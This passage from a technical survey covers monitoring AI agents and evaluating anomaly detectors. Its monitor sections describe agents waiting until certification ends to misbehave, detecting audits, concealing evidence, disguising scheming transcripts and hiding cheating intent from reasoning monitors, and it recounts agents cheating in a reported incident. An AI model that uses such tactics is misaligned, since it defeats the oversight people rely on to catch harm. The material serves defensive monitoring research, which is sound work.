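An adversary can also imitate normal behaviour perfectly by doing nothing wrong until nobody is checking. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, calculates what this costs an operator who tests a system once, certifies it and stops looking. Let p be the rate of harmful events without an attack, v the rate during one, and 1 − γ the chance that an unattacked system passes. An adversary that waits for the certificate passes equally often, and over the next H tasks it causes an expected excess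 of

H × (v − p) × (1 − γ)

If p is 1%, v is 50% and 95% of unattacked systems pass, there are 4,655 extra events in 10,000 tasks. A longer or stricter test does not change this number if unattacked systems still pass as often. The test's guarantee still holds, but only for behaviour during the test.

Singh tried this on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for tool-using agents. Each of 48 test histories ended in a certificate and then continued in two versions, one with the attack switched on and one with it off. The agent violated a security goal in 96 of 192 tasks with the attack on, and in none of the 191 tasks that produced a result with it off.

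The adversary doesn't have to be told when the test ends. In another experiment, a language model controlled the attack and received only unreliable hints about whether the test had ended. On average, it put the chance that the test was over at 7% during the test and 74% afterwards. It caused 2.07 violations per run, compared with 1.41 when the hints were meaningless, although this difference could be due to chance if missing results are counted as evidence against an effect.

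### A monitor that can withdraw permission

The result changes if somebody keeps counting events after certification and can shut the system down permanently. Singh proves that the excess then grows only about as fast as the square root of the number of tasks, even if the adversary knows the rule and watches the monitor's running total.

The monitor uses the betting method described earlier. It divides $1 among H bettors, each of whom bets on a different event rate above a reference rate p₀, and stops the system when their combined wealth reaches 1/α. If the true rate never exceeds p₀, the chance of a wrongful stop is at most α.

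Now suppose that t tasks have passed without an alarm, and a share x of them had a harmful event. The combined wealth is below 1/α, so no bettor has multiplied their starting $1/H by more than H/α. But the bettor whose guess was closest to x has multiplied it by at least about e^(2t(x − p₀)²). Taking logarithms gives

2t(x − p₀)² < ln(H/α) + ε

where ε = (1 − p₀)/(4p₀) allows for the distance between that bettor's guess and x. The number of events above the reference rate is t(x − p₀). Rearranging, and adding one for the event that triggers the alarm, gives

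excess ≤ √[½H(ln(H/α) + ε)] + 1

The proof uses only the count of events, so it doesn't matter how the adversary timed them. The table uses Singh's reference rate of 22.5% and an α of 5%, and assumes that an unchecked adversary causes an event in 88% of tasks.

| Tasks | Most excess events with the monitor | Excess events with no monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22 | 66 |
| 10,000 | 257 | 6,550 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,974 | 655,000 |

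The first bound is 21.57 before rounding, and Singh calculated that the best possible adversary would achieve 13.73. A monitor with a single bettor who expects a rate of 88% does much worse, allowing 35.22. That bettor loses money whenever events occur in less than about 58% of tasks, so an adversary can stay just below that rate indefinitely. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) spread their bets for the same reason in *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems*. The best bet depends on how far behaviour has departed from the norm, which the monitor usually doesn't know.

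The formula is very loose when harm is rare, but the betting rule still works. If the worked deployment could recognise every harmful session immediately, the rule would stop the agents at about the 30th harmful session in a day, compared with the usual 10 a day, and the chance of a wrongful shutdown would be at most 5% a day. If the rule had to count raw alarms instead, the 1,000 daily false alarms would help hide the adversary's sessions. The adversary could add about 145 flagged sessions before the rule stopped the agents. At a recall of 80%, that is about 180 harmful sessions, and more if the adversary chose the kinds the monitor misses.

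Singh also ran the monitor live against an adversary that could see its rule and running total. Each of 48 deployments offered 24 tasks. Violations fell from 12.00 per deployment to 3.81, and the monitor shut down 45 of the 48. It raised no alarm in 48 deployments without an attack. But the average number of tasks run also fell, from 24.00 to 12.21. At the original rate of one violation for every two tasks, the shorter deployments would have had about 6.1 violations each, so ending the work early accounts for most of the reduction.

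The guarantee requires a trustworthy record of harmful events, which is the hardest thing to obtain when an agent conceals its actions. It also limits the number of events but not their severity, so it gives little protection if the first event is a catastrophe. If the operator sets p₀ above the true rate, the adversary can cause additional harmful events until the rate reaches p₀ without raising suspicion.

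### Corrupting the reference data

An adversary may try to shift the detector's reference for normal behaviour. In the earlier drift example, the reference moved 1% of the way towards each new score, and a gap of 3 between the two raised an alarm. An adversary who supplied every score could keep the gap just below 3 and move the reference by almost 0.03 each time, indefinitely, without raising an alarm.

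Marius Kloft and Pavel Laskov, in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2012), showed that the adversary's power is bounded if it controls only a limited share of the data. Suppose the reference updates after every session, and the adversary controls a share ν of sessions. Its sessions pull the reference up, while the others, which average 0, pull it back down. If the reference is at m, its expected movement per session is

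0.01 × [3ν − (1 − ν)m]

This is zero when m = 3ν/(1 − ν), and the reference goes no higher on average.

| Share of sessions the adversary controls | Highest average shift, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.16 |
| 20% | 0.75 |
| 50% | 3 |
| 94% | 47 |

The corruption hardly matters at 5%, but the bound is worthless at 94%, the share of agents that cheated in Vaid's teams after seeing an accepted cheat. An operator can keep ν low by limiting how many sessions any one customer or agent contributes to the reference data, but this fails if many agents misbehave in the same way. The bound also assumes that harmless sessions keep entering the reference data. If the detector began to reject them as anomalies, they could no longer pull the reference back toward harmless behavior.

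### Detection as a game

In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Nilesh Dalvi, Pedro Domingos and colleagues treated spam filtering as a game in which each side weighs gains against losses. A spammer disguises a message if getting it through is worth more than the effort of the easiest change that would fool the filter. A filter can use this information to identify which harmless-looking messages a spammer would have produced by disguising spam, and flag them more readily. In their experiments, such a filter did much better than an ordinary one.

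Agent monitors should rely on features that are hard to fake. Suppose a theft is worth 20 to the adversary. If rewording the agent's reasoning would reduce that gain by only 1, a monitor that relies on wording will soon fail. Avoiding all outside connections might reduce the gain by 50, more than the theft is worth, because the stolen data would have nowhere to go. A monitor that relies on those connections would therefore keep working.

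The analysis covers one move by each side, but a real adversary can respond to the new filter. In *Adversarial Training Makes Scheming Monitors Harder to Evade*, Merkelbach and Hobbhahn (2026) trained a monitor against a model playing the adversary. The model learned to disguise transcripts of scheming, in which an agent covertly pursues its own goals, and they then trained the monitor on the disguised transcripts it had missed. This made the monitor much harder to deceive, even for models that had played no part in its training, and slightly better at detecting scheming in general.

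This result is encouraging because few agent monitors have been tested against adaptive attacks. But the attackers rewrote finished transcripts, whereas a live agent's disguised actions have to work when it carries them out with real tools. The result also doesn't show what would happen if an attacker trained against the improved monitor.

### When random audits deter

A detector can also prevent harm by making it unattractive. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, apply the economics of law enforcement to agents. In a simplified version of their argument, an agent gains G from a violation that nobody detects. With probability q the operator catches it, and it then loses the gain and pays a penalty S. If it stops and reports that it can't do the task, it receives C. The violation pays when

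(1 − q)G − qS > C

Suppose G is 1, C is 0 and the operator catches 5% of violations. A penalty above 19 then makes the violation a bad bet. With people, such penalties soon run into limits such as the offender's wealth, but an AI developer writes the agent's training objective and can set the penalty as high as it likes. Gans and Holden conclude that rare audits can deter every type of agent under three conditions:

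- Evidence of the violation survives the agent's attempts to hide it.
- The agent can't find out before acting whether an audit will take place.
- The penalty can exceed the loss of the reward for the task.

The first condition matters most. If concealment cuts q from 5% to 0.5%, the penalty has to rise from 19 to 199. If an agent can easily erase all the evidence, no penalty is enough. The operator then has to protect the evidence, make concealment harder or reduce the temptation, for example by giving credit for stopping. With q at 5%, raising this credit, C, from 0 to 0.5 cuts the necessary penalty from 19 to 9.

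Stronger auditing can reduce the share of violations caught, because agents that still misbehave hide more carefully. If an operator raises the share of audited sessions from 5% to 10%, but better concealment cuts the chance that an audit detects a violation from 80% to 30%, the share of violations caught falls from 4% to 3%.

If the agent can find out in advance which sessions will be audited, it can behave in those and violate only in the others. If finding out reduces its payoff by k, this strategy yields (1 − a)G − k on average, where a is the share of sessions audited. With G at 1 and k at 0.2, the operator would have to audit at least 80% of sessions to make the strategy unprofitable, however large the penalty.

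An agent that knows in advance which sessions will be audited also makes the audits useless for estimating how often it misbehaves. Zhu and colleagues simulated an agent that knew which 20% of its sessions would be audited. It attempted a violation in 79% of all sessions, but the rate estimated from the audits was zero. Auditing a larger share of sessions doesn't make the estimate valid. Choosing the sessions after the agent has acted does, but by then it is too late to block anything. In a test with a real model, the agent obeyed a planted instruction to behave only when it saw an audit notice. Zhu and colleagues did not show that models look for such signs on their own.

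*Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* examines a related idea, in which the operator hides whether a task is real or a test. An agent that can't tell may reveal its aims in a test, and may behave well in real tasks in case they are tests. Hiding the difference removes the visible certificate that Singh's adversary waits for, provided the agent can't infer from hints which kind of task it has.

Gans and Holden use their conditions to explain the Hugging Face incident. Most of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board had never been solved by any OpenAI model, so honest work would probably have earned nothing, and stopping also earned nothing. The worst penalty the agents expected was disqualification, which could take away only their credit for the task. With S and C both at zero, attempting to cheat is never worse than stopping. The evidence of the main violation survived the agents'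 attempts to alter it, so larger penalties and unpredictable audits might have deterred them.

### Training on the monitor's verdicts

A penalty influences an agent only if the agent has been trained to avoid it. The obvious way to do this is to reduce the agent's reward whenever the monitor flags its behavior, but this also rewards the agent for misbehaving in ways the monitor misses.

Suppose an agent cheats in 100 of 1,000 training runs and the monitor flags 80 of them. Training discourages the cheating in those 80 runs and rewards it in the other 20. If the flagged kind of cheating disappears and the unflagged kind stays the same, cheating falls from 10% of runs to about 2%, but the monitor's recall falls from 80% to zero. The alarms stop, and the operator may conclude that the problem is solved. The remaining cheating may then grow, because it still earns a reward.

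OpenAI researchers observed something like this in 2025. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Bowen Baker, Joost Huizinga and colleagues penalised a coding model when a monitor found an intention to cheat in its written reasoning. After enough of this training, the model still cheated often but no longer revealed it in its reasoning. They recommended against putting strong training pressure on the reasoning of advanced models. In its October account of its monitoring system, OpenAI likewise says it aims to monitor agents "without incentivizing obfuscation or evasion".

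*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a broader rule for groups of agents that keeps both the monitors' scores and the content of messages between agents out of any training signal.

Such a rule limits how a developer can use a monitor's verdicts, which are some of the developer's best information about misbehaviour. The developer can still use them to fix the cause. If a monitor detects agents cheating on a faulty test, as in Vaid's experiments, the developer can correct the test or reward agents that report the fault. A developer who does train on one monitor's verdicts can keep a different monitor out of training to check whether misbehaviour has declined or only become harder to see.

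A developer that never trains on the monitor's verdicts may still select for concealment by discarding model versions that raise many alarms. This pressure is much weaker than that from training, because choosing one of eight versions gives at most three bits of information about the monitor, while training can use the monitor's verdicts on millions of runs. But the pressure builds up if the developer keeps rejecting versions until one passes.

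## What is wrong with time-series anomaly benchmarks

Operators usually choose a detector based on published test results. In time-series research, many of these results come from a few benchmarks, each with data, labels marking the anomalies, and a rule for scoring detectors. For years, much of the data had serious faults, and a popular scoring rule let random guesses beat leading detectors. Researchers have since built better benchmarks but still disagree about which methods are best.

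### Four flaws in the data

In *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, Wu and Keogh (2020) examined the datasets that most papers used, which came from Yahoo, NASA, the software company Numenta and a research group that had recorded server data. They concluded that most of the series had at least one of four flaws, and that much of the field's recent progress might be an illusion.

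Many of the anomalies are trivial to find. In about half of the NASA series, the anomaly changes the recorded value by many orders of magnitude. In others, a varying signal suddenly becomes constant, which a program can detect by checking whether three values in a row are the same.

Anomalies are also far too common in some series. In a few NASA series, a single anomaly covers more than half of the test data, and one server series has 21 separate anomalies in a short stretch. As the base-rate calculations showed, a detector will have much higher precision on such data than where anomalies are rare.

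Some labels are wrong. Numenta's New York taxi demand data has five labelled anomalies: the city's marathon, Thanksgiving, Christmas, New Year's Day and a blizzard. Wu and Keogh found at least seven other events that equally deserved a label, including Independence Day, Labor Day and the protests over the death of Eric Garner. If a detector found all seven, the benchmark would count them as false alarms. Wu and Keogh also attribute the marathon anomaly to the clocks changing on the same day.

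Finally, anomalies in the Yahoo and NASA data tend to come near the end of a series, probably because many recordings stop when a machine fails. Wu and Keogh call this run-to-failure bias. A program that always flagged the last point would have a good chance of being right without using the data.

These flaws make any score hard to interpret. A perfect score on mislabeled data suggests a mistake or even fraud, and a good score on trivial data may be no better than a decades-old method would get.

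### One line of code

To make "trivial" testable, Wu and Keogh defined it as solvable with one line of code in the programming language MATLAB, using only basic operations such as means and differences. For the Yahoo data, they used a line that flags a point when the jump from the previous value is unusually large:

|xₜ − xₜ₋₁| > u × mₜ + c × sₜ + b

Here mₜ and sₜ are the mean and standard deviation of the jumps in a moving window of k points, u is 0 or 1, and c and b are adjustable numbers. A second version of the line leaves out the absolute value, so it reacts only to upward jumps. For each series, Wu and Keogh searched for settings that would pick out the labelled anomalies, and they found such settings for 316 of the 367 series (86%). For 193 series, a fixed limit on jump size was enough.

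The line would not necessarily be a good detector, because Wu and Keogh chose its settings separately for each series with the labels available, which an operator could not do. It also did better on Yahoo's synthetic series (272 of 300 solved) than on the real ones (44 of 67).

In a Numenta forum thread on *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, one reader objected that a fair test would use the same line of code on all 58 of Numenta's series, because the hard part is handling such varied data. This is a reasonable objection to using the line as a rival detector. But *TimeSeriesBench* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers typically train a separate model for each series, so many of the complex detectors did not face that difficulty either. If a single threshold on the jumps can find the anomaly in a series, a neural network's success on that series is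 little evidence that the network was needed.

### One anomaly per series

Wu and Keogh recommended abandoning the old datasets and offered a replacement, the UCR Anomaly Archive. It has 250 series from fields such as medicine, sport and industry, each with exactly one anomaly in its test data. For each series, the detector returns the location it ranks as most likely to be anomalous, and its score is the share of series in which that location is correct.

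Wu and Keogh used two methods to make sure the labels were correct. Some anomalies are natural, and a second recording confirms them. For example, a subtle anomaly in one patient's pulse coincides with an abnormal heartbeat in an electrocardiogram taken at the same time. Other anomalies are artificial but plausible. In a recording of a person with an uneven gait, Wu and Keogh replaced one right-foot step with a left-foot step. Nine out of ten volunteers could find the change by careful inspection.

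The main drawback is that a detector never has to decide whether there is an anomaly. Wu and Keogh acknowledge this and suggest testing for false alarms separately. Agent monitoring needs that separate test. A detector that picked out the most suspicious step of every session might do very well on such an archive, but in the worked deployment it would raise an alarm in all 99,990 harmless sessions each day.

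Liu and Paparrizos (2024), in *The Elephant in the Room*, object that real series usually contain several anomalies and that many of the archive's anomalies are artificial. They also argue that labelling only the most prominent anomaly leaves other suspicious stretches marked as normal, the same kind of labelling error that Wu and Keogh criticised. They don't think trivial anomalies always justify excluding a dataset, because sophisticated detectors sometimes fail even on these.

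Liu and Paparrizos's own benchmark, TSB-AD, contains 1,070 series from 40 datasets. Four people inspected the data for flaws, and detectors helped check the labels. According to the project page for *The Elephant in the Room*, TSB-AD kept 228 of the 250 UCR series, 259 of the 367 Yahoo series and 28 of Numenta's 58. Liu and Paparrizos therefore used selection to repair what Wu and Keogh had considered impossible to fix.

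This selection may have introduced its own bias. To turn recordings from many sensors into single series, Liu and Paparrizos ran several detectors on each sensor's data and kept the series on which the best detector scored highest. This removes badly labelled data but can also remove real anomalies that no current detector finds. A later check is meant to separate hard anomalies from bad labels, but it also relies partly on detectors.

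### Point adjustment

Even good data can produce misleading results if the scoring rule is wrong. The usual score is F1, which is high only if precision and recall are both high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Researchers often score time-series anomaly detectors on each point separately. This seems harsh when an anomaly lasts for hundreds of points, since a single alarm may be enough for an operator to react. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022) gives this as the reason for point adjustment, a rule that Xu and colleagues introduced in 2018. If a detector flags any point in an anomalous stretch, the rule counts every point in that stretch as detected, but it does not adjust false alarms.

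Suppose a series has 10,000 points, including ten anomalous stretches of 100 points each, and a detector flags 5% of all points at random. It flags about 50 of the 1,000 anomalous points and 450 of the 9,000 normal ones. Precision is 10% and recall is 5%, so F1 is about 0.07.

Point adjustment counts every point in an anomalous stretch as detected if the detector flags at least one of them. A detector that flags 5% of points at random has a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of flagging at least one point in a stretch of 100. It therefore gets credit for about 994 of the 1,000 anomalous points, while its 450 false alarms stay the same. Precision rises to 69%, recall to 99% and F1 to about 0.81, although the detector has learned nothing about the data.

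Random guessing scores even higher when anomalies are longer. If the 1,000 anomalous points formed one continuous stretch, a detector that flagged 0.5% of points at random would almost certainly flag at least one point in it and raise only about 45 false alarms, for an F1 of about 0.97.

Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection*, showed the problem mathematically and in experiments. With point adjustment, random scores matched or beat the best published detectors. Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, repeated the test by flagging each point with a probability of one half. On SWaT, a dataset from a water-treatment testbed, these random flags had an F1 of 0.96 with adjustment, higher than any of the seven published methods in the comparison, and 0.22 without it. On the server data, random flags scored 0.89 with adjustment,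 and only two of the seven methods did better.

Tuning a detector for the adjusted score can also make it worse in practice, because a detector with noisy output is more likely to hit each anomaly at least once. Liu and Paparrizos found that many recent deep-learning papers still used point adjustment in 2024.

### Scoring rules that replaced it

The idea behind point adjustment is still sensible for an operator who needs only one alarm per incident, so Si and colleagues keep it but change how much each anomalous stretch counts. In one version, every stretch counts once, regardless of length. In another, a stretch of k points has a weight of ln(k + e), so a 100-point anomaly counts about 3.5 times as much as a one-point anomaly, instead of 100 times.

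Other researchers have restricted when the adjustment applies. Kim and colleagues proposed giving credit for the whole stretch only if the detector flags at least a set share of it. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) describes a rule that requires an alarm within the first few points, which makes random guessing score much lower. The table shows how the random detector in the worked example would score under each rule.

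| Scoring rule | What the random detector gets credit for | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Every point separately | 50 of 1,000 points | 0.07 |
| Point adjustment | 994 of 1,000 points | 0.81 |
| Adjustment only after an alarm in the first three points | 143 of 1,000 points | 0.18 |
| Adjustment only if at least 20% of the stretch is flagged | 50 of 1,000 points | 0.07 |
| Each stretch and each false alarm counted once | 9.9 of 10 stretches | 0.04 |

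The last rule comes closest to an operator's experience: 10 real incidents among about 460 alarms.

Range-based measures, which Tatbul and colleagues proposed in 2018, also look at how much of each stretch a detector finds. In the version that Sarfraz and colleagues use, recall is the average of the following quantity over all anomalous stretches:

((L − 1)/L)ⁿ⁻¹ × share of the stretch flagged

L is the length of the stretch, and n is the number of separate detections that overlap it. A detector that flags 50 of 100 points gets 0.50 if they form one block but 0.46 if they form ten blocks of five, because an operator would receive ten alarms for one incident. Precision uses the same formula with real and predicted stretches swapped. The random detector's range-based F1 is about 0.06.

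All these scores require a threshold, and researchers often choose the one that gives the best result on the test data. An operator can't do this, because it requires knowing the labels in advance. Correia and colleagues warn that most papers choose thresholds without considering real-world conditions.

Threshold-free measures combine the results at every threshold, so nobody has to choose one. One example is the area under the precision-recall curve. Unlike AUROC, this area falls as anomalies become rarer, and for random scores it roughly equals the share of points that are anomalous.

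A further difficulty is that a detector may react slightly before or after the labelled start of an anomaly, and the label itself may be inexact. The Volume Under the Surface, or VUS, allows for this by adding a buffer on both sides of each anomaly. An alarm at distance d from the anomaly, within a buffer of length b, earns partial credit of

√(1 − d/(2b))

The label value falls from 1 at the edge of the anomaly to about 0.71 at the far end of the buffer. VUS is the average area under the curve across all buffer lengths up to a maximum. One version uses the precision-recall curve and another the ROC curve.

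Liu and Paparrizos compared ten measures and recommend the precision-recall version of VUS. In their tests on synthetic examples, random anomaly scores got 0.09 on this version and 0.72 on the ROC version. Affiliation F1, another popular measure, is based on the distance in time between alarms and anomalies. Random anomaly scores got 0.70 on it, and a detector whose alarm came entirely before the anomaly got 0.95.

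Paparrizos helped create VUS, so an independent test is useful. *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) compared random scores with the best of six real detectors on each series in the UCR archive. The table shows how often a random score reached at least 90% of that detector's result, for different numbers of random attempts that Lyu could choose from.

| Measure | One attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 41 |
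|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1 | 11% | 60% | 98% |
| AUROC | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| VUS, ROC version | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 2% | 5% | 8% |
| VUS, precision-recall version | 2% | 5% | 8% |

The newer measures therefore work well if researchers report a single run, but some fail if researchers run a method many times and report the best result. The precision-recall measures were the most reliable, though they too became vulnerable on Numenta's data with many runs. Part of the reason is that a random score can achieve a high AUROC by luck when a series has only one anomaly, but its precision stays low because nearly all points are normal.

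VUS can still score poor detectors too highly. Sylligardos, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection*, found that the average VUS of a random score on TSB-AD rises from 0.03 with no buffer to 0.16 with buffers of up to 128 points. Their variant, AutoVUS, chooses a buffer for each anomaly and detector by comparing the gain from the buffer with the gain random scores would get. With the same maximum buffer, the random score's average falls to 0.04. In one example, a detector that reacted only near the anomalies had a VUS of 0.69, while one that fluctuated throughout the series had 0.61. Their AutoVUS scores were 0.61 and 0.26.

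### Rewarding early detection

None of the measures in Lyu's table scores an early alarm higher than a late one. Wu and Keogh illustrate why this matters with a pump that weakens every night for ten nights, spoiling a batch each time. A detector that flags the first failure can save ten batches, while one that flags only the last saves one. Both find one anomaly out of ten, so their recall is the same.

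The Numenta benchmark, which Lavin and Ahmad described in 2015, has a score designed for such cases. It places a window around each labelled anomaly and gives more points for an alarm near the start of the window than near the end. It subtracts points for false alarms and missed anomalies.

Wu and Keogh object that the Numenta score is extremely difficult to interpret and that almost nobody uses it. A detector could lose points by being late, missing anomalies or raising false alarms, and readers can't tell which from the total. *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) also found that random predictions may get fairly high Numenta scores.

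A limit on the delay, such as counting only alarms within three points of an anomaly's start, is easier to understand. But it requires labels that mark the start correctly. Some datasets don't have them, so Si and colleagues report this result only as a supplement. An operator could instead ask for the average delay at a stated rate of false alarms, which statisticians use to compare methods such as CUSUM.

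### Simple methods against deep ones

The case for complex detectors looks much weaker with better data and scoring rules. In 2022, Sebastian Schmidl and colleagues published a comparison of 71 methods, 22 of them neural networks. No method was best everywhere, and the deep-learning methods were not yet competitive even though they needed more computation.

Liu and Paparrizos criticise that study for in effect penalising methods that had no result because they crashed or ran out of time. The study also tuned each method's settings on a single synthetic dataset, which could have disadvantaged methods that need careful tuning.

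Sarfraz and colleagues ran a more direct test, comparing published methods with very simple ones. One was principal component analysis (PCA), a standard statistical technique. It finds the main ways a system's sensor readings vary together during normal operation, then rebuilds each new reading from those patterns alone. A reading that PCA rebuilds badly gets a high anomaly score.

The table gives F1 without point adjustment. GDN, a neural network that models the relationships between sensors, was the best of the seven published methods on every dataset shown.

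| Dataset | GDN | PCA |
|---|---|---|
| SWaT, water treatment | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| WADI, water distribution, all 127 sensors | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| WADI, 112 of the sensors | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| SMD, servers | 0.53 | 0.57 |

PCA did better each time. The choice of sensors also mattered more than the choice between these methods. Leaving out 15 of WADI's sensors raised GDN's score by 0.22, so scores from papers that use different subsets can't be compared.

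Sarfraz and colleagues then trained a linear model to imitate the output of each of several neural networks. The copies detected anomalies about as well as the originals. On SWaT, for example, GDN scored 0.810 and its linear copy 0.808. Anything the networks had learned beyond a linear function made almost no difference to detecting these anomalies.

This is strong evidence about the published methods but weaker evidence about deep learning in general. Sarfraz and colleagues themselves say researchers should stop using SWaT because of its flaws. They also suggest that current datasets are both too easy and too hard, because nearly all methods find the same anomalies and miss the same ones. A complex model can't show an advantage if no anomaly in the test requires a complex model to detect it.

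TSB-AD tested 40 methods more fairly by tuning each on a separate part of the data and avoiding point adjustment. On series with one variable, PCA applied to short windows ranked first, and most of the top 12 methods were statistical. Neural networks did better on series with several variables, where a simple convolutional network and the recurrent network OmniAnomaly ranked in the top three alongside PCA.

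The kind of anomaly also affected the ranking. Foundation models, large models trained on many time series, did well at finding single unusual points, and TimesFM, a forecasting model, came first on these. Statistical methods were better at finding longer anomalous sequences. Liu and Paparrizos say this is partly because the forecasting models predict only the next value from a limited window, so during a long anomaly they soon base their predictions on anomalous data.

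### The ranking in 2025 and 2026

Newer work has partly addressed the critique. In *PaAno*, Park and Kang (2026) tested a small convolutional network on TSB-AD without point adjustment. It outperformed the earlier methods, including transformers and foundation models, on both univariate and multivariate series.

PaAno cuts normal data into short overlapping windows and trains a small neural network to turn each window into a list of numbers, so that similar windows get similar lists. It stores a set of these lists and scores new data by their distance from the nearest stored ones. This is close to nearest-neighbour distance, an old statistical method, except that the network learns which windows count as similar. Deep learning can therefore improve on simple methods under fair conditions, but there is still little evidence that a large model is necessary.

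Success on a benchmark also doesn't guarantee success elsewhere. Liu, Lee and Paparrizos note in *TSB-AutoAD* that a detector that performs well on one dataset may fail on another. Si and colleagues tested detectors on series they were not trained on, as happens when a company launches a new system. They found that general time-series models still struggled to beat methods designed for anomaly detection. With foundation models, the training data may also include the test series. Liu and Paparrizos note that MOMENT, one of the best foundation models in their comparison, had anomaly-detection datasets in its training data.

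Testing practice has improved more slowly than the methods. *Bridging Classification and Reconstruction* (2026) uses 314 series from the UCR archive and TSB-AD on the grounds that the older datasets are unreliable. *TAB* (2025) offers another new benchmark, meant to correct both the data and the test procedures. But in *Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2025), Boggia, Teixeira de Lima and Malaescu still include the NASA and server data so readers can compare their results with older ones. They add that the UCR archive contains only single-variable series, so it can't replace the older datasets for systems with many sensors.

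*Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* concludes that it remains unclear which methods perform best, largely because evaluation is flawed. *Future of Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) adds that researchers still lack a clear definition of an anomaly in data with several variables, which is a more basic problem. The New York taxi data had the same problem. Without an agreed definition, two careful people can label the same series differently, and a detector's score will depend on whose labels the tester uses.

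### An earlier lesson from network security

Researchers in intrusion detection had already learned how misleading a benchmark can be. In 1998 and 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory ran large evaluations for the defence agency DARPA, simulating an air force base's network with ordinary traffic and inserted attacks. The organisers of KDD Cup 1999, a data-mining contest, turned the 1998 data into about five million training records, each describing one network connection. Researchers kept using these records for many years.

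The KDD Cup data had some of the flaws that Wu and Keogh later found in time-series benchmarks. Attacks, which were supposed to be the anomalies, made up about 80% of the training records. In 2009, Mahbod Tavallaee and colleagues reported that about three-quarters of the records were duplicates. A detector could therefore get a high score by recognising a few very common attacks.

In his detailed 2000 critique of the DARPA evaluations, John McHugh objected that Lincoln Laboratory had not shown that its simulated traffic resembled real traffic in the ways that cause false alarms. Real networks are full of faulty programs and odd but harmless connections. Axelsson also suspected that the simulated traffic had too little variety.

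In 2003, Matthew Mahoney and Philip Chan showed that the simulation had left traces that could be used to identify the attacks. Every internet packet carries a "time to live", a number that each router reduces by one. In the 1999 data, this number was usually 127 or 254 in normal packets but 126 or 253 in attack packets, because of how the laboratory had set up the simulation. A detector could use this difference to find attacks without recognising anything harmful about them.

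Mahoney and Chan then mixed in real traffic from a university server, which made such traces less useful. The five detectors they tested found fewer attacks, but the reasons for the remaining detections were more plausible.

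## How detectors for AI agents are tested

Tests of agent monitors repeat several of the faults that Wu and Keogh found in time-series benchmarks. Harmful sessions are far too common in the test data and can often be identified by simple cues, and few researchers check whether a good score on one benchmark carries over to another. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, measured how much this matters for detectors of agents that an outsider has hijacked with planted instructions.

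Abbasi and colleagues first audited eleven evaluations of detectors that read an agent's recorded steps, including those of TraceAegis, Trajectory Guard and TrajAD. In test sets that mixed harmful and harmless cases, between 16% and 86% of the cases were attacks or anomalies. No evaluation varied that share, and only four reported a measure that doesn't depend on a single threshold. Six included no test on a second benchmark, and the other five had only a partial one, for example on outside data with anomalies but no harmless sessions. Only the evaluation of a detector called Praetor used attackers who adapt to the detector. Abbasi and colleagues found these works through targeted searches, so they may have missed some better tests.

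### Rare attacks and hard harmless cases

Abbasi and colleagues trained simple detectors on AgentDrift, a benchmark of 12,536 synthetic sessions in five fields, including banking and medicine. About 44% of the sessions contain an attack. The harmless ones include 1,500 "hard negatives", which are difficult to tell from attacks.

One detector was a logistic regression, a standard method that adds up weighted features. Its features were the number of calls to each tool and ten measures of the agent's behaviour, such as the number of steps and the length of the tool results. Its AUROC was 0.879. At a threshold that caught 80% of attacks in the training data, it flagged 77% of attacks and 19% of harmless sessions in the test data.

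If half the sessions were attacked, 80% of this detector's alarms would be correct. At an attack rate of 2%, 7.6% would be correct, or about 12 false alarms for every correct one. In the example deployment, where 10 of 100,000 daily sessions are harmful, the detector would catch 8 of the harmful sessions and raise about 19,000 false alarms a day.

Precision also depended on which harmless sessions the test contained. The detector flagged 12% of the ordinary ones but 39% of the hard negatives. At the same 2% attack rate, its precision was 11.7% with only ordinary harmless sessions, 7.6% with the benchmark's mix and 3.9% with only hard negatives. A developer could therefore triple this detector's apparent precision by testing it on ordinary harmless sessions instead of hard negatives.

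Failed attacks are another difficult case. The detector flagged 22% of sessions in which the agent read a planted instruction and ignored it. A security team may want to know about the attempt, but the agent did nothing wrong, so testers have to state how they count these alarms.

### Unfamiliar tools

Operators keep adding tools, so agents will use some that were not in a detector's training data. Abbasi and colleagues define tool coverage as the share of tool calls in the test that use a tool from the harmless training sessions. They lowered coverage without changing anything else by hiding a random selection of tool names from the detectors during testing.

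The table compares full coverage with zero coverage. The sequence model is a small recurrent neural network that reads the tool calls in order.

| Detector | AUROC, all tools known | AUROC, no tools known | False-positive rate, all known | False-positive rate, none known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28% | 28% |
| Behaviour and tool counts | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19% | 66% |
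| Sequence model | 0.936 | 0.674 | 5% | 74% |

The detectors' ranking reverses completely. The crossover is at about 50% coverage, so a company that replaced half its agents' tools could lose all the benefit of choosing the more complex detector.

This happens because unfamiliar tools give the detectors inputs they never learned to handle. The sequence model represents every new tool by a single "unknown" symbol, which never occurred in training, so the numbers attached to that symbol are meaningless. In the regression, a session with only new tools has a count of zero for every tool, which pushes the score towards "attack" by a fixed amount, whatever the agent did. The regression also learned its weights for behaviour alongside the tool counts, and those weights rank sessions less accurately when the counts carry no information.

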